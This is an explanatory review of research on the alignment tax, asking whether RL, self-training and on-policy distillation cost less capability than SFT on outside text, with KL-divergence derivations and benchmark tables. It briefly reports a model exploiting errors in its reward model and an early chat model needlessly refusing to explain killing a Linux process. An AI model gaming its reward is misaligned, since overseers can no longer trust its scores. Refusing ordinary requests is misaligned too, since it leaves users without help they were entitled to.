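# Does training on a model's own outputs reduce the capability cost of alignment?

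## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and follow the developers' rules. This training can make a model worse at mathematics, science or coding, a loss researchers call the alignment tax (or the safety tax, for safety training). *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case in a small reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Training the model on short refusals raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 99.5% but lowered its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%.

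Those refusals came from outside the model. To imitate sentences it would rarely have produced, a model must change a good deal, and some of that change may harm abilities unrelated to safety. If so, training on text the model wrote itself should do less damage. Several groups have tested this idea, many of them on open models with one to eight billion parameters. Their results are hard to compare because "the model's own outputs" can mean answers the model wrote once before training, answers it writes afresh at every training step, or someone else's answers that it has rephrased.

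### The alignment tax and forgetting

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the model's score on a fixed suite of general tests before alignment, minus its score on the same suite afterwards. A positive number is a loss, and in the case above the tax is 39.3 percentage points. In theory the "before" model is freshly pre-trained, but experimenters, including Sun and colleagues, often start from a model that its developer has already tuned to follow instructions. Their figures therefore leave out any capability lost in that earlier tuning. The starting model, written π0, is the model before the training under discussion, and π is the model in training.

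The size of the tax also depends on which tests are used and how the model was trained. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, therefore treats the tax as a set of trade-offs that appear under particular protocols, and warns against assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

Forgetting occurs when training a model on one task makes it worse at other tasks it could do before. Researchers have studied this in neural networks since the 1980s, usually under the name catastrophic forgetting. The alignment tax consists of the forgetting that alignment training causes, plus some side effects that are not forgetting. Sun and colleagues name several other contributors to the tax, including poorly calibrated refusals, the choice of training data and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

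A model's helpfulness score can fall because it refuses harmless requests. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls an early chat model that would not explain how to kill a Linux process because it could not help to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Such a model may well know the command, so the remedy is to correct the refusals rather than restore lost knowledge. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, found that the damage depended on the training method. Supervised training produced a safe model that also refused harmless requests, while preference training produced accurate refusals in broken Hausa.

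Much of the controlled evidence on forgetting comes from training on arithmetic, chemistry or instruction following, without any safety training. It applies to the alignment tax only to the extent that safety training reduces capabilities in the same way.

### How the training methods work

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It generates a response by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each token in y when it was drawn.

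Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a file of prompts and finished responses. For each pair, the training program runs the model over the response, reads the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the model's weights to raise those probabilities. The model generates no text during this process. Plain SFT doesn't mark which tokens matter, so when a response refuses a request, the wording that conveys the refusal and the style around it are all targets.

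In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the responses it trains on. It samples several for one prompt, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and the update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Suppose a model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group average of 0.25 gives the correct attempt a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, works this way and also rescales the weights. After the update, the model samples new responses. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from a simple deterministic function that, for instance, compares the final answer with a key. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the second kind a verifiable reward.

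Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two loss functions next to each other:

- SFT minimises −E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from a fixed outside source.
- RL minimises −E[A(x,y) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π itself. A is the weight from the example above, the reward relative to other attempts at the same prompt.

The formulas differ in where y comes from and in the weight A, which can be negative. If A is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the RL update is the same as sampling from the current model and doing SFT on its correct answers. So RL and SFT on self-written text are not clearly separate, and much depends on how often the model writes new text.

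Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The simplest version is SFT on the teacher's responses. A richer version gives the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In both, the student usually trains on text it did not write. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this is a weakness, because once the student takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue.

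On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the response and the teacher score each token. In the version Lambert describes, the score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher would have given the token 60% and the student gave it 30%, the score is positive and the update makes the token more likely. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, presents the method as a combination of SFT and RL. It trains on the student's own text, as RL does, but provides a signal at every token, as SFT does. RL typically provides one score for the whole response.

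In self-distillation, the teacher can be as simple as a copy of the student, rather than a stronger model, with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback on a failed attempt. This information improves the copy's predictions, and training moves the student towards those predictions without the information in its own prompt.

### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outputs, it is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)), with each output weighted by its probability under P:

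KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose the starting model, π0, answers a prompt "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the trained model, π, answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. With natural logarithms, KL(π0‖π) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51, while KL(π‖π0) is about 0.37. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners often call it one.

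The order matters. If further training cuts the probability of "no" from 10% to 1%, KL(π0‖π) rises from 0.51 to 1.61, while KL(π‖π0) rises only from 0.37 to 0.64. KL(π0‖π) rises sharply when the trained model stops doing something the starting model did. Shenfeld and colleagues use KL(π0‖π), averaged over the prompts of the new task, to predict forgetting. In this report, "drift" means this measure. RL runs often include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and Lambert gives the usual form of that penalty in the opposite order, KL(π‖π0).

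### Who wrote the text, when, and with what help

The training methods differ in four respects, and experiments often change several of them at once.

| Method | Who wrote the response | When | Prompt in view | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human data | People | Once | Training prompt | Imitate everything |
| SFT on a stronger model's outputs | Another model | Once | Training prompt | Imitate everything, or only correct answers |
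| Self-rewording | The model itself | Once | Helped: an outside response to reword | Imitate everything |
| Filtered self-training | The model itself | Once | Training prompt | Imitate only correct answers |
| Iterative self-training | The model itself | Each epoch (one round of training) | Training prompt | Imitate only correct answers |
| RL | The model itself | Each step | Training prompt | A reward for the response |
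| On-policy self-distillation | The model itself | Each step | Training prompt for the student, helped prompt for the teacher copy | Per-token scores from the teacher copy |

Off-model data are responses written by people or by a different model. On-policy data, in Song and Zheng's strict sense, are responses sampled from the model in its current state. A response that the model wrote many updates ago is stale, because the model would no longer write it with the same frequency, and a new score from a teacher does not change that. By this standard, filtered self-training uses self-generated fixed data, not on-policy data.

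The prompt matters because a model can write a text under one prompt that it would rarely write under another. When a model rewords a refusal from an outside source, its prompt includes that refusal. The reworded version may therefore contain content that the model would rarely have produced from the request alone, which is the prompt used in training.

A model can also train on fresh samples of its own output and still be learning to match text from another source. In SPIN, a method Song and Zheng cite, the model writes new responses in every round, and training teaches it to favour fixed demonstrations over those responses.

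We can therefore learn little about the effect of authorship by comparing RL with SFT on a stronger model's answers, because the writer, the timing and the training signal all change together. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) tests some intermediate cases. One run used answers from a larger model and another used answers from the starting model, with the same correctness check applied to both sets, so the two runs differ mainly in which model wrote the text. A third run drew new answers from the model at the start of each epoch, which mostly changes the timing.

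### Why the gain must be equal

A method can avoid forgetting by teaching the model nothing, so comparing how much different methods make a model forget also requires measuring how much it learned. Chen and colleagues report both. The gain is the increase in accuracy on the trained task between the starting model and the trained one. The drop is the average decrease in accuracy across a set of other tasks, so a negative drop means that accuracy on those tasks improved on average. This average can hide large changes, since a ten-point loss on mathematics and a ten-point gain on general knowledge cancel out.

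Comparing how much two models forget can mislead if they have not learned the trained task equally well. Chen and colleagues trained models on the models' own filtered answers at the default learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and at a tenth of that rate. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the models did not reach the same accuracy on the trained task, even with more epochs. If the paper had reported only forgetting, the lower rate would have seemed to solve the problem.

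Shenfeld and colleagues handle the problem by training dozens of models with SFT and RL under different settings, then plotting each model's score on the new task against its score on the old ones. The best models for each method form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other setting tried for that method does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. Comparing the two frontiers at the same new-task accuracy avoids relying on one lucky or unlucky choice of settings.

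For alignment training, the gain is an improvement in safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a stated target, which consists of a named safety evaluation and a tolerated rate of violations. Methods are therefore compared at the same level of safety. However, a model that refuses everything will meet a target that counts only harmful answers. A fair test of two safety methods also needs harmless requests, because methods with equal safety scores can differ greatly in how often they refuse needlessly.

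### The recurring benchmarks

The same few tests of capability turn up in most of these experiments:

- **MMLU** tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with 12,032 questions across 14 disciplines.
- **MATH-500** is a set of 500 advanced mathematics problems.
- **GPQA Diamond** consists of 198 graduate-level science questions.
- **IFEval** tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

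Scores on the smaller test sets are noisy. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that answers about half correctly has a standard error of roughly 3.6 percentage points, and a fall of three or four points may be chance. The same calculation for MMLU-Pro gives about half a point. The wording and layout of the test prompt also affect scores. Lambert warns that formatting can reduce a model's performance from 60% to near zero, and a model that no longer answers in the form the grader expects will appear to have lost capability even if it can still solve the problems.

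## What full alignment pipelines have cost in capability

Developers first measured the alignment tax on whole training pipelines in 2021 and 2022, using models that are now obsolete. The results remain relevant because the two main pipelines used reinforcement learning, which trains models on their own outputs, and the models still lost capability.

### Anthropic's early measurements

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first tried a very mild intervention. They put 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before every request and left the model's weights unchanged. They also trained models to behave as though those conversations were present, a method they named context distillation. This is an early form of self-distillation, although they compared student and teacher on text from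 a large general corpus rather than the model's own outputs.

The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, both the prompt and context distillation lowered scores slightly at every size, although changing the test's formatting affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

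In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied a stronger alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to the same range of model sizes. In RLHF, the reward comes from a preference model trained to predict which of two responses people will choose. The team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

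"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that RLHF severely lowered small models' average score on seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher after RLHF when the test prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Programming scores followed the same pattern, even though the feedback data contained almost no code. The gain in programming was modest, and a suitable prompt helped the original code model slightly more than RLHF did, which suggests that RLHF mostly drew out an ability the model already had.

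The small models may have done worse because of unreliable scores as well as limited capacity. Nearly all the human comparisons used to train the preference model involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so its training data included little of the kind of text a small model writes. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Bai and colleagues also caution against extrapolating from small models to large ones. That caution applies to much of the later research on forgetting, which also uses small models, although a recent small model is far more capable than its 2022 equivalent.

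### InstructGPT and pretraining text

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 models into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example responses for SFT and ranked model outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to train the language model against that reward. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

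PPO alone lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested with worked examples in the prompt. F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
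| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether one statement follows from another (%) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The losses varied by test. PPO lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation but only 3 on HellaSwag, and the score on RTE, a test with only 277 questions, went up. At Anthropic the losses had shrunk as models grew, but at OpenAI they did not. On SQuADv2 the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 11 points, the 6-billion model 10 and the 175-billion model 18. The two projects differed in many ways, including their tests and the size of their reward models. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of language model, while Anthropic trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters.

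Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by continuing some pretraining during RL. For every response the model wrote, they added eight examples from GPT-3's original training data and combined the two gradients, weighting the pretraining gradient by 27.8. In the table, this eliminates the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. It helped less on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples, with GPT-3 scoring 27.5, PPO 13.1 and the mixed version 15.2. The extra text doubled the training time and had little effect on how the contractors rated the responses.

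Ouyang and colleagues also tried to fix the losses with a stronger KL penalty, raising it to 100 times its default strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. A likely explanation is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts. A model can therefore stay close to its original behaviour on customers' requests while changing on reading comprehension, where the penalty does not apply.

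### Why training on its own samples did not prevent the loss

In both pipelines, the RL stage trained on responses the model had just written. Controlled comparisons generally find that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but these pipelines' results show that it can still cause a good deal. The three early papers and a later one suggest several possible reasons, though their results can distinguish only some of them.

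The later paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), measures the capability lost in the RL stage alone. The researchers first tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then trained it with rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the current model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the model did SFT on those responses. All the responses used for training in this stage therefore came from a recent version of the model. Even so, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling as the reward rose. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

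It is hard to attribute the whole tax to the earlier SFT stage on human text. Lin and colleagues measured capability lost after that stage had finished. Bai and colleagues had no SFT stage apart from context distillation, and their small models still lost capability. For InstructGPT, the SFT column in the table can't serve as the "before" score for PPO, because PPO began from a different SFT model, trained for two epochs instead of 16 and with some pretraining text mixed in. But Ouyang and colleagues also tracked the 1.3-billion-parameter model through an RL run that was twice the usual length and included pretraining text. The model began RL with better scores than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 and ended slightly below GPT-3 on both.

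That run and the steady declines that Lin and colleagues observed also suggest that longer training is one cause of the capability loss. But a model that trains for longer usually gets more reward too. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π0), so higher reward came with a larger change in the model. None of these experiments shows whether a model loses more capability in a long run than in a short run that reaches the same reward.

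A flawed reward model could also be responsible. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one for RL and the other as a check. Their scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, scores from the preference model used for RL kept rising while the other gave lower scores, which suggests that the model being trained was exploiting errors in the reward. The experiment measured reward, not benchmark scores, so it does not show that those errors damaged reading or translation. Testing that would require repeating the run with a reward free of such errors, such as a check against a known answer.

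The range of prompts probably also matters. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on requests from its customers, about 57% of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming and about 18% for classification or question answering. A model that samples its own responses to such requests gets little practice at the tasks in the table. This fits with the success of pretraining text, which is far more varied. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data were critical to maintaining the model's abilities, but they did not test whether a wider range of RL prompts would have had the same effect.

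Finally, some of the loss may come from how the tests are scored. Bai and colleagues note that RL makes a model's outputs less varied, so a rigid test format can require answers that the trained model would rarely give. OpenAI's scoring cut off each response at the first line break and compared the rest with a short reference answer. A model that had learned to reply in full, helpful sentences would lose points even if it understood the passage. The worked examples in the prompt should have reduced this problem by showing the expected format, but none of the papers measures how much remained.

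### Averaging the weights before and after

Mixing in pretraining text requires access to that text, which most developers of open models do not publish. Lin and colleagues found that a much simpler method usually worked better. They took the weights of the model before RLHF, θ0, and after it, θ, and computed a weighted average of the two:

(1 − α)θ0 + αθ

Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and 1 gives the new one. Values in between give different trade-offs between reward and capability, with no further training.

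Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights or outputs, and using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, all reduced the alignment tax but gave up some reward. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every case. It also beat a KL penalty in tests with PPO. Even when the replayed pretraining text was four times the size of the alignment data, averaging did better than replay on common-sense questions and translation, but worse on reading comprehension.

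The comparison was not perfectly even. Lin and colleagues tested the weight penalties and LoRA by retraining the starting model on a fixed set of winning responses from a completed rejection sampling run. Those methods therefore learned from text that later versions of the model had written, while averaging used the finished RLHF model directly.

The effect of averaging varied across the network's layers. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both reward and benchmark scores, perhaps because these layers handle basic features of language that every task needs. Lin and colleagues then developed a version that gives each third of the network its own mixing ratio. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a public model already trained on preferences. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate on a test of helpfulness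 from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and the comparison leaves out Zephyr's scores before preference training, so it does not show how much of the original loss the method recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the alignment tax but does not eliminate it.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

In their paper on continual learning, Sun and colleagues propose gradient projection, which acts during training and leaves the training data unchanged. A gradient describes how a small change in each weight would affect a loss. Before each safety update, the method removes the part of the gradient that would also affect the model's loss on samples of general data.

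Suppose a model had only two weights. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the general-data gradient points along (1, 0), the method discards the 3 and updates with (0, 4). In general, if the columns of U are the directions to protect, made perpendicular to each other and scaled to length one, the safety gradient g becomes

g − U(Uᵀg)

This leaves the loss on general data unchanged for a very small step. The protected directions shift as the model trains, so Sun and colleagues recalculate them every few steps, using only 100 to 200 examples for each ability.

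They compared the method with several others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 10,000-example safety dataset each time. The runs below used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response in a pair. StrongReject measures how well the model resists harmful requests, and a higher score is safer.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
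| None (starting model) | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO, then weight averaging | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| DPO with general data mixed in | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO with gradient projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Plain DPO lowered instruction following by 26 points, and projection recovered nearly 23 of them. But projection also scored 12 points lower on safety, so the two runs did not learn equally well. Mixing in general data preserved instruction following slightly better than projection did, but only because the model learned almost nothing about refusing harmful requests. LoRA is a fairer comparison because its safety score was close to projection's. Projection scored 5 points higher than LoRA on IFEval and 2 points higher on MMLU.

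The best evidence for projection comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Sun and colleagues trained with SFT and then DPO. With projection, the model scored slightly higher on StrongReject (97.1 vs. 95.5 without it) and much higher on IFEval (64.0 vs. 51.9), where it nearly matched the starting model's 64.3. But its MMLU score was 1.5 points lower.

The paper's headline average gain across ten tests is less informative. It averages percentage changes from the starting model, so a tiny absolute change on a test with very low scores can dominate. When Llama went through SFT and then DPO, projection raised this average from 19.7% to 33.0%. Projection would have lowered the average without SimpleQA, a test of factual recall on which the model's score went from 0.3% to 3.3%.

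Projection also protects only what the developer thinks to include. In one test on Qwen, protecting truthfulness alone restored the SimpleQA score but lowered instruction following, and protecting both truthfulness and helpfulness gave a better balance. Projection adds moderately to training time. An SFT run took just under three hours with it, compared with an hour and 50 minutes without it and just over four hours with general data mixed in.

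Training on a model's own outputs therefore has to compete with methods that need little compute and work on existing datasets. It could also be combined with them, because projection changes the update, averaging changes the finished weights, and neither depends on the source of the training text.

### Fresh or fixed preference pairs

DPO makes it possible to change the source of the text while keeping the training method the same. Each training example has a preferred response, y₊, and a rejected one, y₋. The loss is

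−log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π0(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π0(y₋|x))])

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. In the standard version the pairs come from a fixed dataset. In the on-policy version, the current model writes new responses and a preference model ranks them.

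Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM*, compared the two kinds of pair on three models. The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. One preference model labelled both kinds, so that differences in labelling would not affect the result. Each model went through two rounds of training. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's responses to reference responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a helpfulness test, after correcting for length.

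| Training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, fixed pairs | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, fresh pairs | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Two rounds, both fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Two rounds, fixed then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Fresh pairs were three times as effective as fixed ones for Llama-3, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. Two rounds of fresh pairs took it to 44.5%. The version of Zephyr used here had been through SFT only, and it learned more from fixed pairs at first. After one round of fixed pairs, fresh ones became much more useful. Phi-2, the smallest model, got worse when its training began with fresh pairs.

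Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. A model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from high-quality responses close to what it already writes. This is plausible, since a weak model choosing between two of its own poor answers has little to learn from. Training on a model's own outputs can therefore fail because the model is not yet good enough to produce useful examples.

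AlpacaEval 2.0 measures only whether responses are helpful. It doesn't test whether the model has become worse at mathematics or reading, so the comparison can't show which kind of pair causes less forgetting.

Lin and colleagues measured capability when they compared rejection sampling, which uses the model's own recent responses, with DPO on a fixed dataset. Rejection sampling gave a consistently better trade-off between reward and capability. But Lin and colleagues call the comparison unfair, because rejection sampling trains directly on the reward used to measure success and DPO does not. The methods also differ in their training signal, so the advantage may have little to do with whether the model wrote the text it trained on.

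## Theory: why learning from its own samples should change a model less

Two papers from autumn 2025 try to explain why reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that when a task has many correct solutions, RL tends to find one close to the starting model. Chen and colleagues argue that RL can learn a new task without taking probability away from old behaviour. Both arguments simplify heavily, and papers from 2026 have extended them and found gaps.

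### The closest distribution that is always correct

Suppose a prompt has a finite number of possible answers, some of them correct. Let p(y) be the model's probability of giving answer y, S the set of correct answers, and p(S) their total probability. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers yields each correct answer with probability p(y)/p(S), written p(y|S). If one correct answer was four times as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards.

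Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions q that are always correct, this filtered one has the smallest KL(q‖p). The proof takes a few lines. For any correct answer, p(y) = p(S) × p(y|S). Since q gives probability only to correct answers,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y|S)) − log p(S) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − log p(S)

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is zero when q is the filtered distribution and positive otherwise, so the filtered distribution is the closest to the model, at a distance of −log p(S).

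The minimum distance therefore depends only on how often the model was already right. It is 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for a model that is right half the time, and 4.6 nats for one that is right 1% of the time. A model that refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time must therefore move at least 4.6 nats on that prompt to refuse it always, whether it trains on its own refusals or on refusals written by someone else. If the model never gives a correct answer, filtering leaves nothing to train on.

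### From filtering to reinforcement learning

RL with a reward of 1 or 0 amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as two alternating steps. The first keeps only the current model's correct answers, which gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model. The second adjusts the model to fit that distribution as closely as possible. The steps then repeat with new answers from the adjusted model.

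Their theorem states that this process converges to

π† = the π in P* ∩ Π with the smallest KL(π‖π0)

where Π is the set of policies the model can represent (a policy is a distribution over answers) and P* is the set of policies that are always correct. So RL would end at the closest perfect solution even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nothing similar holds for SFT on outside text, which ends wherever the text leads.

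The theorem requires a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, a convex family of policies and some regularity conditions. The detailed version in the paper's appendix asks for more:

- The policies form an exponential family, which means that each one comes from multiplying fixed base probabilities by e raised to a weighted sum of fixed features.
- Every policy in the family gives every answer some probability.
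- At least one policy in the family is always correct.
- Each fitting move is exact, or the errors over all the moves add up to a finite total.

The second and third conditions conflict, because a policy that gives every answer some probability will sometimes be wrong unless every answer is correct. The perfect policy is better understood as a limit the model approaches. More seriously, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, the distributions a neural network can represent do not generally form an exponential family, so a real model may not converge to the closest solution.

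### An example with four answers

Suppose a model can answer an algebra question in four ways. A (factorising) and B (the quadratic formula) are correct, while C and D contain mistakes. The table compares two ways of training the model to 98% accuracy.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on its own filtered answers | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
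| Trained on a teacher who prefers B | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 2.10 | 2.86 |

The two trained models are equally accurate, but the second has moved much further from the starting model. The extra distance, about 1.5 nats in one order and 1.6 in the other, comes from switching from A to B. If distance causes forgetting, learning the teacher's preference for the quadratic formula makes the model forget more without making it more accurate.

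The example stops at 98% because a perfect model would give C and D no probability, which would make KL(π0‖π) infinite. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the lemma to success rates below 100%. For any such rate, the closest policy keeps the starting model's proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, as the second row of the table does. This holds for both directions of KL divergence.

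That partly closes a gap in the argument. The theorem concerns KL(π‖π0), but Shenfeld and colleagues find that KL(π0‖π) predicts forgetting better. The two measures agree on which policy is closest to the starting model, but they can rank the others differently. A model that gives the correct answers A and B a probability of 0.49 each has a KL(π‖π0) of 0.81. So does a model that gives B a probability of one in a million and A the rest of the 0.98. But KL(π0‖π) is 1.37 for the first model and 2.40 for the second, because the second has almost stopped giving an answer that the starting model gave 10% of the time. A proof that RL keeps KL(π‖π0) low, but not at its minimum, would therefore not show that it keeps KL(π0‖π) low.

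### What small gradient steps do

In practice, models trained with RL tend to stop producing the less common correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a correctness reward does not depend on how a model divides its probability among correct answers. Every policy that is always correct gets the maximum reward, so the path of training determines which one the model reaches.

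That path favours whichever correct answer is already more common, because the model samples it more often and training therefore raises its probability more often. Lochab and colleagues show that, for two correct answers y₁ and y₂, the expected change in log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) at each step is proportional to π(y₁) − π(y₂), so the gap widens at an increasing rate. An answer whose probability falls far below one in K, where K is the number of samples per prompt, will rarely appear in a batch and is unlikely to recover. In a toy experiment with three correct answers, nearly all the probability ended up on the one that the model had preferred at the start. When the three started with equal probability, chance differences in sampling determined which one came to dominate.

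The effect is easy to calculate for the four-answer example if the model has one adjustable score per answer and takes very small, exact gradient steps. With RL, it reaches 98% accuracy with a probability of about 0.96 on A and 0.02 on B. KL(π‖π0) is then 0.74 and KL(π0‖π) is 1.42, compared with the lowest possible values at that accuracy, 0.60 and 1.27. The RL model is therefore not as close to the original as it could be, but it is far closer than the model trained on the teacher's answers. If training continues, B's probability keeps shrinking.

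The theorem gives a different answer because it assumes that the model fits each filtered distribution fully, or nearly so, before filtering again, whereas a gradient step moves it only a small part of the way. Fully fitting the first distribution would mean training on a large, fixed set of the starting model's own correct answers. By this reasoning, fixed self-generated data should do at least as well as RL. But Chen and colleagues found that it caused much more forgetting, so the theory must leave out something important. One possibility is that a model can't learn from a small sample how often to give each correct answer. They generated only five responses per prompt, and training twice on the few correct ones may teach the model to repeat those particular responses.

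### SFT and RL as two directions of KL divergence

Chen and colleagues start from the distribution that training aims for, π*, rather than from the starting model. In SFT, π* is the source of the demonstrations. For one prompt, the SFT loss is −Σ π*(y) log π(y). Since log π(y) equals log π*(y) minus log(π*(y)/π(y)),

−Σ π*(y) log π(y) = KL(π*‖π) + H(π*)

H(π*) is the entropy of the demonstrations, a measure of how varied they are. Training the model cannot change it, so minimising the SFT loss also minimises KL(π*‖π).

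For RL, they include the usual KL penalty. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π‖π0), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The target is

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward, with E as the average over the model's own answers, gives

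E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0) = β E[log(π*(y)/π0(y)) − log(π(y)/π0(y))] + β log Z = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

The last term doesn't depend on π. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), which is the SFT divergence with its arguments swapped.

The two accounts are closely related. In the four-answer example, a penalty strength of about 0.26 makes π* identical to the second row of the table. Chen and colleagues used a weaker penalty of 0.05 in their main experiments. At that strength, π* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so its answers are almost always correct.

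The terms "forward" and "reverse" KL are confusing here because the two papers measure from different models. Shenfeld and colleagues use forward KL to mean KL(π0‖π), the divergence between the starting model and the trained one. Chen and colleagues use it to mean KL(π*‖π), the divergence between the target and the trained model. The reverse KL that RL is said to minimise is measured against the target, so it does not directly measure how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

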